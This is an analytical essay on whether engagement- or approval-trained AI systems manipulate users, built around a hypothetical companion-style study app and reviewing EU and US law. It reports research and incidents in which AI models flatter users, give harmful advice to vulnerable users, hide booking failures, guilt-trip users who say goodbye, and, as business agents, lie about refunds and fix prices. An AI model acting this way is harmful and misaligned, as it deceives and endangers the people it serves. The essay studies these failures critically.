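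An incentive to manipulate does not guarantee that a system will do so, since it may have too little data or training to learn how. It also depends on the period over which the system maximises its reward. A recommender cannot addict someone with a single video, but one that maximises use over months could learn to change a person's habits gradually.

Carroll and colleagues use intent to distinguish systems that reliably act on their incentives from those that produce a behaviour by fluke. By their definition, a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as following "a reasoning or planning process" about how that behaviour affects an objective. They do not claim that such a system has a mind, and they insist that its designers remain responsible for making it safe.

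The paper describes several ways to detect intent. Under a definition by Henry Ashton, one of its authors, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The study app could have sent an ordinary goodbye, its training data include how long users stayed, and longer stays raise its score. But it would be hard to show that the app foresaw the effect of its messages, because an investigator cannot simply read a language model's expectations.

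Another approach, from Kenton and colleagues, avoids that difficulty by testing whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If lonely users began to leave sooner when the app sounded sad, further training would make sad replies rarer, which suggests that the app sends them because of their effect. But a copy of the app that no longer learns would keep sending them. The training process, which Firm B runs, is what adapts to users' reactions, so this kind of intent is hard to separate from Firm B's decision to keep rewarding minutes of use.

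Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, since a person who knows about an influence and accepts it is being persuaded. They find it harder to say what a person must know for an influence not to be covert. Users may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how it was trained, or that it is operating at all. Surveys help only a little because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

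Researchers can measure harm by comparing how a person fared under the system's influence with how they would have fared without it. But people's views and habits change anyway, and researchers must make value judgements about which changes are harmful. For example, a program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and students may have asked for that.

Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Including intent requires measuring it, and researchers do not agree on how. A definition without it may cover accidents, such as a harmful message that a system sends once while trying replies at random. The study app's first sad goodbye was an accident of this kind, but such replies were no longer accidents once training had made them common whenever loneliness came up.

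### The argument that manipulation requires intent

A defender of Firm B could combine the points in favour of intent into one argument:

1. Manipulation requires a manipulator.
2. The same method of influence can be manipulative or harmless, depending on the aim behind it.
3. The aim must be to mislead someone or to hide the influence. Wanting a result is not enough.
4. When software learns a behaviour by itself, nobody has such an aim.

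If all four premises are true, the study app did not manipulate its users, at least before anyone at Firm B knew what the app was doing.

Manipulation plausibly requires a manipulator, since bad weather can make people spend more on comfort food without manipulating them. But the study app differs from the weather because its training selected messages for their effect on users. Klenk would say that this selection gives the messages a function, which is enough to make their influence more than an accident. Someone who thinks the manipulator must be human could point to Firm B, which chose what the training rewarded.

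Noggle uses two cases of conditioning to argue that aims matter. In the first, a psychologist provides therapy by conditioning a patient to have desires that the patient thinks he has reason to have. In the second, according to a well-known story, B. F. Skinner's students manipulated him by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. But the cases also differ in their results. The patient gains a desire that he endorses, while Skinner gains one that he has no reason to have, so the examples do not prove that the aim makes the difference.

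Requiring an aim to mislead or hide is the weakest step. Klenk gives the example of a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he cooked. He makes the threat openly. He wants her to eat, and any damage to her judgement is a side effect. If this is manipulation, a person can manipulate by using whatever works to get a result. Carroll and colleagues cite a similar view from the philosopher Marcia Baron, that a manipulator must intend to achieve something but may be merely reckless about how.

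Noggle could reply that people need to know when they are breaking a rule. That is a good reason not to blame someone who could not have known. It is a weaker defense for a company that can compare how users respond to different messages. The law already holds careless drivers responsible for risks they failed to notice.

Probably nobody at Firm B had such an aim before month 3. Carroll and colleagues offer a way to attribute intent to the software, but by intent they mean a pattern in behaviour, which does not show that any person meant to mislead. A definition of manipulation cannot settle whether a court could treat that pattern as the company's intent, because that is a question of legal doctrine.

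### Three test cases

Suppose a casino uses software to vary a slot machine's lights, sounds and near misses (spins where two symbols match and the third stops just out of line). The software keeps whatever brings in the most money per hour. It settles on frequent near misses, and nobody at the casino asks why they work.

Noggle would not call this manipulation, because nobody is trying to give players a false sense that they are about to win. Klenk would, because the casino wants people to keep playing and selects the display by revenue alone. Susser and colleagues' answer depends partly on what players can reasonably assume. They argue that the influence of graphic warnings on cigarette packets is not hidden, because smokers understand roughly why the warnings are there even if they know nothing about the psychology. Players know that a casino wants their money, but may assume that near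 misses happen by chance. The influence would then be hidden, but it would count as manipulation only if the casino intended to hide it.

A recommender that learns to hold attention with outrage is harder to classify, because many users already suspect that it does this. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that her Twitter feed favours emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still comes away more resentful of the media and the left. Klenk thinks someone has manipulated her. Susser and colleagues would probably disagree, because she understands what is happening. On Noggle's view, a writer manipulates her if he stirs up anger that he considers unjustified, but not if he sincerely shares it. The company that ranks posts by the attention they get may have no view about whether the anger is justified.

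Carroll and colleagues consider it plausible that recommenders have learned to promote angry posts, and note that companies have had to deliberately rank such posts lower. But angry posts may also spread because people like to write and share them, so their popularity alone does not show that a system learned to exploit anger.

The study app comes closest to ordinary deception. It tells users that it will be hurt if they leave. If it has no feelings, users who believe it are mistaken and feel misplaced guilt. Users can see the message, but not that training made it common because it keeps people online. Under the definitions of both Noggle and Susser and colleagues, this was not manipulation by Firm B before month 3, because nobody there intended to mislead users or hide anything.

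Klenk could call it manipulation from the start. Firm B wanted people to use the app for longer, and its score rewarded extra minutes regardless of what kept people there. Thumbs-up ratings could reward a show of affection as well as a helpful explanation.

The answer is less clear if a manager reads the support ticket, understands it, and leaves the app running because usage is high. She knows that the app is misleading lonely users, but she may be indifferent to that and want only the extra minutes of use. In the criminal-law terms of *Borden*, she may be acting knowingly but not purposely. Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to lead someone astray, so even her knowledge might not be enough to make this manipulation.

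### Which legal questions depend on the definition

The choice of definition matters most when a law prohibits manipulation without defining it, or adds a word that suggests intent. The EU's AI Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) connects that word with the behavioural notion of intent that Carroll and colleagues use. On that reading, a systematic pattern in the study app's replies could count as purposeful, while a single random message would not. If the word instead refers to a person's purpose, an investigator would need evidence of what someone at Firm B wanted.

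The definition also affects whether a warning is a defence. If manipulation must be hidden, Firm B might avoid manipulating users by telling them that it trains the app to keep them online and that the app's sadness is one result. On Klenk's view, the warning would not be enough if Firm B still selected messages only because they worked. Klenk gives the example of a marketing expert who knows why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

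Lawmakers can regulate manipulation before philosophers agree on how to define it. Carroll and colleagues note that US law requires intent for manipulation of financial markets, while UK law does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a right against manipulation that would need only an approximate definition, covering the forms that governments have good reason to regulate.

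Many other questions have the same answer under every definition. A court can decide whether the study app made a false statement, whether users came to harm because of it, and whether a safer design was available, without deciding whether its conduct was manipulation. If a law requires proof that users lost some of their ability to choose, calling the conduct manipulation is not enough. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so any loss of autonomy needs its own evidence. Whether Firm B should have acted on the support ticket before month 6 depends on what a careful company would have done with it.

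## Evidence that training for approval or engagement produces manipulation

How quickly a careful company would have acted on the support ticket depends partly on what it already knew about training a system on users' reactions. By late 2026, a fair amount of evidence was available. Laboratory studies show what caused the manipulation, but most of them use simulated users. Evidence from real products usually leaves the cause uncertain.

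### How a few users can shape training

As in the study app example, ratings and minutes of use count the same whatever the reason for them, so people who respond well to being flattered, frightened or misled push training towards such replies. Even a few such people can affect how a system behaves if it can recognise them. Suppose 98% of users give an honest reply a thumbs-up 60% of the time and a flattering one 30% of the time, while the other 2% approve of honest replies 20% of the time and flattering ones 80% of the time. A system that has to treat everyone alike gets the most approval by being honest, at 59.2% compared with 31% for flattery. A system that can recognise the 2% can raise approval to 60.4% by flattering only them.

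The company would see approval rise by about one percentage point, and most users would notice nothing. Whether a system can do this depends on what information it has about each user. A chatbot has enough if it stores earlier conversations or if the user mentions being lonely in the current one.

### Recommenders that change what people want

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were studying this problem in recommenders, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) asked whether a recommender would learn "user tampering", changing people's opinions to get more clicks later.

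Their definition of user tampering does not refer to anyone's intentions. It compares the trained system with one given the same training in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on what people later want. The trained system exploits user tampering if the two would recommend different things in at least one situation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a Q-learning program, the same type of algorithm that Calvano and colleagues used for pricing, to recommend 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user. Each article was left-wing, centrist or right-wing, and the program was rewarded for clicks. The five simulated users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. Seeing an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side afterwards.

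The program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what left-wing users liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, before returning to left-wing ones. It learned to tamper with every user except the centrist.

A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks. The most left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so 30 left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.1, up to the experiment's ceiling of 75%. Seven right-wing articles would be enough to reach the ceiling. The other 23 articles could then all be left-wing and would get about 17 clicks, for a total of almost 18 including clicks on the right-wing articles.

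Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, based on social media studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's own. The experiment therefore shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people or whether any platform's recommender has learned to use it.

### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

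*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test with a language model. The test started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. The model talked to users simulated by Llama or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and these simulated users rated its replies.

The researchers updated the model using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, then repeated the cycle with the new version. They call this method iterated KTO, after Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It suits the data companies can collect for free, because it needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a conversation rather than a comparison of two replies to the same message.

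| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Help with bookings | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
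| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky choices. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a chef who used to take heroin was nervous about a food critic's visit, and the model told him a small hit was a great idea. In another, it encouraged an organ transplant patient to skip a dose of medication. As with the study app's sad goodbyes, nobody had written or asked for these replies.

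In these first runs, every user's ratings rewarded harmful replies. That is realistic for a failed booking, since no user can see the error, but many people who talk about addiction or anger want honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rewarding harmful replies. They also gave the model a short history of each user, which contained clues to the user's character. The model learned to give harmful replies to the 2% and behaved normally with everyone else.

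The researchers illustrated this with two versions of one user, a man who shouts at his staff and wife and wants to control his temper. When the history described him as independent, the model praised his courage and suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When it described him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and he should assert his dominance.

In further experiments, half of the users rewarded harmful replies, and the clues to which users did so were less obvious. The results suggest that a model can also learn to tell the two groups apart from small differences in a user's first message, or from the user's response to its first reply, though this was sometimes harder.

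### Why filters and safety training fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, which was not particularly effective even when these made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer while remaining just as harmful in therapy conversations.

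The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove those it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it made the manipulation subtler. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage people from booking. When the booking system failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model said that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. The filter was better at catching lies than evasions, but evasions, like lies, kept users from learning about the error.

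In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the model could still become harmful by learning from borderline examples that the filter let through.

Public tests were also little help in finding the problem. Models trained entirely on users who rewarded harmful replies often scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity tests as they had before training. For the therapy model trained with 2% of such users, the difference in scores disappeared. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. An AI judge could recognise the more obvious harm, but only in conversations like those used in training, which outside testers usually do not have. The company that runs the training is therefore much better placed than anyone else to find the problem.

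The models' written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. When the researchers gave the models a private space to think before answering, some of the reasoning was consistent with strategic manipulation, but more often the models produced arguments for whatever training had rewarded. An investigator looking for a plan to deceive might therefore find only a sincere-sounding argument for bad advice.

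The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as a small minority of real people would give similar ratings. They also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks when models were trained on human evaluators' approval. GPT-4o-mini did most of the grading for harm, so its errors could affect the measured rates. The experiments also provide little evidence about manipulation over weeks or months, because training became unstable when the researchers extended it to as many as ten exchanges.

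### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

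The new version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' clicks, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

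OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the results were good. Its automated evaluations showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to win approval would be likely to do well in them.

None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later admitted this was the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

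Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that any use of thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. These views are compatible because training on the data can improve most replies and still reward harmful ones to a few people.

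### Companion apps that plead with users to stay

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner, and their makers earn more the longer people use them. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has found that about half of the users of one such app, Replika, have a romantic relationship with their AI companion (Harvard Gazette, *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025).

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when people try to end a conversation with a chatbot. It first measured how often people say goodbye. In three datasets, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

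They then audited six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.ai. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot before saying goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, 43% of the replies used one of six manipulative tactics. For example, a chatbot would try to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, or ask whether the user wanted to see a new selfie.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Even that increase may amount to only a few extra messages, since people normally write little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase.

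The tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app and criticise it to others, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. Training that rewards keeping users for a year might therefore discourage pleading, even though training that rewards longer sessions would favour it.

The audit cannot show whether anyone designed these replies, because it recorded only what the chatbots wrote. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that companies may embed the tactics to keep people using their apps. But training for engagement could produce the same messages, as it does in the study app example. A language model might also imitate the stories and online conversations it was trained on, in which lovers often beg each other to stay.

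De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, because they expected it not to use these tactics. This comparison can help show whether commercial incentives matter, but it cannot show whether the tactics were designed or emerged from training, because the same incentive may shape both a designer's choices and the training process.

There is some reason to suspect that training for engagement led to unintended manipulation by Chai's chatbots. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Chai's developer described training chatbots for engagement with millions of users. They think this training could explain reported cases in which a Chai chatbot encouraged a vulnerable person to do something very harmful, but they have no direct evidence that it did.

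An investigator could look for the source of the manipulation by reading an app's system prompt and comparing the chatbot's replies to users' goodbyes before and after tuning. If the prompt includes an instruction to make users feel guilty, someone at the company chose the tactic. If guilt-inducing replies become common only after the company tunes the model to increase minutes of use, training is the likelier cause.

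### Business agents that deceive customers

A model may also deceive people without further training if its instructions give it a goal that deception would help it achieve. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the AI safety company Andon Labs, had 20 commercial models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. They told the models to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

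Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, and others invented company policies to avoid returns. When four agents shared a market and could email one another, some fixed prices, and three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate.

The agents also had to pay for the computing they used, so careful thought cost them money. Their logs show that they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review. No one had told them to ignore customers, but a profit goal and a charge for thinking together made it worthwhile.

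Soltes considers the misconduct deliberate and says the logs can resemble evidence of a guilty mind. But the pricing experiments with DeepSeek agents also found that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what drives it, so the logs should be read with caution. Deliberate or not, this behaviour can result from an ordinary instruction to maximise profit, even if the deployer never tunes the model.

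Newer models have not improved steadily. Inc. reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds in Andon Labs' simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no such deception in a later version, which also joined fewer price cartels but ran its business less successfully. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. In August, Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

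Andon Labs thinks that models behave this way when their training rewards it. That is plausible, but the simulation tests finished models, so it cannot confirm how they acquired the behaviour. Deployers can learn little about how the next version of a model will behave by testing the current one.

Evidence from real businesses is much scarcer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven physical vending machines run by AI agents, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Employees there are probably quicker than most customers to notice when a chatbot is misleading them.

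### What a developer could foresee in late 2026

A company that now trains a chatbot on approval or minutes of use can foresee that the chatbot may learn to flatter, mislead or pressure some users. A small company might not read machine learning papers, but OpenAI explained its failure in plain language in May 2025, and lawsuits over companion apps have drawn more attention to the risk. Companies that deploy agents also received official notice in March 2026, when the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators that includes the CMA, published a paper on AI agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin advised businesses to read it and noted that some models already in commercial use had shown the troubling behaviour it describes, though only in simulations.

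Such a company can also foresee that average ratings, general tests and filters may all miss the problem, so it needs to check directly how the model behaves with vulnerable users.

The scale of the harm is much harder to predict. None of these studies measured how often training for engagement leads models to manipulate real users, or how many of those users are harmed.

In the study app example, Firm B therefore had good reason to look for manipulation before the ticket arrived in month 3. It chose what to reward and had records of the conversations. It could have compared the app's replies to the same goodbye from a lonely user and a contented one, both before and after tuning. Firm A could foresee that some customers would tune its model on engagement, but it did not choose Firm B's reward or see how users responded.

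The ticket changed Firm B's position because it reported a known type of failure in the company's own product. OpenAI began withdrawing its update three days after completing the release. OpenAI had far more staff and data than a small app company would, but Firm B took three months to do anything.

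## Laws that prohibit manipulative effects whatever the intent

Several laws could apply to Firm B even for the months before the support ticket, because they prohibit certain effects on people whether or not anyone intended them. The most specific is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

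The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The fullest interpretation is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Courts and national authorities do not have to follow these guidelines but are likely to find them persuasive, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

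An authority must first show that a company placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it. The Act excludes research and development before that point, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes. Firm B could not rely on this exclusion, because it tuned the app on ratings from people already using it.

The system must also use a prohibited technique. Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice, work outside a person's awareness. The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so a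 guilt trip can qualify even though it does not fit the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

The simplest case against Firm B is that the study app used a deceptive technique, because the app's claim that it will be hurt is false if it has no feelings.

The technique must then materially distort behaviour, meaning that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An authority normally considers the average member of the group affected, but it can look at particular individuals when a system tailors its messages to them. This exception matters for the study app because the app changed the behaviour of only one user in fifty. Firm B's records could show that lonely users stayed longer after a sad goodbye than after an ordinary one. The authority would still need evidence that guilt or a false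 belief kept them there, since they may have stayed simply because the conversation was better.

The harm must be significant. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and its seriousness depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. An extra half hour of chat would not be enough, but months of lost sleep or a growing dependence on the app might be. The Commission's own examples give some idea of where the line falls:

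| Likely prohibited | Probably allowed |
|---|---|
| A companion app makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour | A companion app holds users' interest with a human-like manner, without creating unhealthy attachment |
| A well-being chatbot leads some users to exercise without rest or water, at the risk of a heart attack | A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, at the cost of temporary discomfort |
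| A chatbot offers fraudulent products that cause large losses | A music service infers users' moods to choose songs, but limits how many depressing ones they hear |

Finally, a plausible causal link must connect the technique to the distorted behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's personal life. Firm B would argue that lonely people are more likely to become depressed whatever app they use. This is a serious answer to a claim about one user, but it is weaker against an authority, which can compare thousands of conversations and needs to show only that significant harm was reasonably likely.

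### "Purposefully manipulative" and "effect"

Article 5(1)(a) seems to contradict itself. It refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but it applies when they have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the wording changed during the negotiations. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques intended to distort behaviour. Lawmakers later added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to unintended distortion.

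The two words are consistent if "purposefully" describes the technique and "effect" describes its result. For example, a shop might deliberately display a countdown clock to hurry its customers, and impair their judgement without meaning to. But this reading does not settle the study app case, because nobody at Firm B chose the technique either.

The European Commission goes further and applies the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". It explains, citing the paper by Carroll and colleagues, that a system may learn manipulative techniques from training data that contain many examples of them. A system may also learn them because they win approval when people rate its replies, almost exactly as happened in the study app example. The Commission adds that the provider, the deployer or the system itself can have the objective of distorting behaviour.

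Firm B could reply that "purposefully" must exclude something, and that only people have purposes. It could also cite the Commission's view that the prohibitions should be narrow because they carry the highest fines. A court might accept this argument for manipulative techniques, but is less likely to accept it for deceptive ones, because the Commission lists those separately and does not require a purpose for them. The Act's wording is ambiguous, however, since "purposefully" could apply to both "manipulative" and "deceptive".

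### The exception for incidental behaviour

The Commission also makes an exception that could protect a careful company. If manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", the system does not count as using a purposefully manipulative technique, provided the company has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Commission treats chatbots that occasionally make up facts similarly if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health and education.

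The Commission does not define "incidental". The study app's first sad goodbye was probably incidental, because it came from random variation. The later ones helped raise the app's score. Firm B did not test the app carefully, but even if it had, it would have difficulty calling those later goodbyes incidental.

Precautions might still help a company later, in the assessment of whether harm was reasonably likely. There the Commission asks whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures. The well-being chatbot in the Commission's example is prohibited partly because the provider took none. Under this interpretation, Article 5(1)(a) comes close to a negligence rule and does not require intent. That makes it fairer to companies, but an authority may have to investigate a company's testing as well as its product. Intent still matters when authorities set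 a fine, because the Act requires them to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent.

No known published decision has applied Article 5(1)(a), so it remains untested. The Future of Privacy Forum considers its threshold high and some of its elements very subjective. An authority may therefore prefer to bring its first cases under consumer law, where it does not have to prove significant harm.

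### Harmful manipulation in the general-purpose AI code

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which could apply to Firm A. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply. Its safety chapter covers only the most powerful models and names "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

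The code's definition covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, directed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. An election campaign that used a model to deceive millions of voters would clearly qualify. An app that pleads with 2,000 lonely users probably would not. If Firm A's model is powerful enough and Firm A has signed the code, it must examine how well the model can manipulate people, but that examination might not reveal what the model later learns from Firm B's tuning.

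### Unfair commercial practices in the EU

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects consumers from traders that mislead or pressure them. National authorities can prohibit a practice without proving intent, negligence or actual loss. They need to show that the practice caused, or was likely to cause, the average consumer to make a transactional decision he or she would not otherwise have made.

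The Court of Justice applied this strictly in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable customer who wanted to change providers asked UPC when his paid period ended, and UPC gave him a date about a month too late. He asked to end his contract on that date, and UPC charged him for the extra period. UPC argued that it had made an honest mistake that affected one person and cost him very little. The court held that UPC's lack of intent was irrelevant, and that a single false statement to a single consumer could be a misleading practice.

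The same reasoning could make Firm B responsible for the study app's first false goodbye, which the AI Act would probably excuse as incidental. The app's claim to have feelings misrepresents what kind of product it is. An authority would also have to identify a transactional decision, and a user who stays for another half hour may not buy anything. But the Commission's guidance on the directive already treats the decision to continue using a service as transactional, and a court would probably agree.

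An authority could argue instead that the app used an aggressive practice. The directive prohibits undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure that significantly limits informed choice. It also blacklists certain practices as always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. The study app's plea is similar, but the blacklist item concerns purchases and the trader's own livelihood, so the authority would still have to prove that the plea was unfair.

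Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is closer to a general ban on manipulation. Online platforms may not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission relied partly on this rule when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. X had let anyone buy a blue check mark, which users had known as a sign of a verified identity.

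Article 25 probably does not apply to the study app, because it covers only online platforms, which store users' content and distribute it to the public. The app only holds private conversations. Article 25 also excludes practices that the consumer directive or EU data protection law already covers, so it adds little to those laws.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close much of this gap. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from using an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. For some widespread infringements,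 the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The proposal would also make the case against the study app easier. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision and that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. But those circumstances would have to be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, so ordinary loneliness might not qualify, though severe isolation after a bereavement might.

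Article 17 of the proposal covers features that encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that Article 17 mainly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models.

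Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, has an interest in stronger rules, but the example of the study app supports the criticism, because users who believe the app will suffer without them are among the least likely to turn off its emotional replies. The proposal should also state that providing an off switch is not a defence to a charge of manipulation under Article 10.

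The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, addresses companion chatbots more directly. Providers of chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) notes that the duty would also cover general conversational chatbots, and asks how a provider can test for harm that may take months to appear. If the study app is open to schoolchildren, Firm B could breach the duty without wanting them to become dependent, and its choice to reward minutes of use would make dependence more likely.

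### Deception and unfairness under US law

In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive and unfair practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the same section it uses against unfair methods of competition in pricing cases. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. If a company directs a practice at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

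The study app's claim is material because it changes how long people stay. Firm B's best defence is that no reasonable adult believes a study app can be hurt. The FTC could answer that the app made the claim to people who had just told it they were lonely, and that its effect on them is evidence some took it seriously. But a user can feel guilty without quite believing the claim, so the law on deception may not cover everyone the app affected.

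A practice can be unfair even if it misleads no one. Under a test that Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), the pest control company Orkin had raised annual fees for about 200,000 customers whose contracts promised a fixed price. Orkin argued that it had relied in good faith on its lawyers' advice, but the appeals court held that this did not matter because unfairness depends on the injury to consumers.

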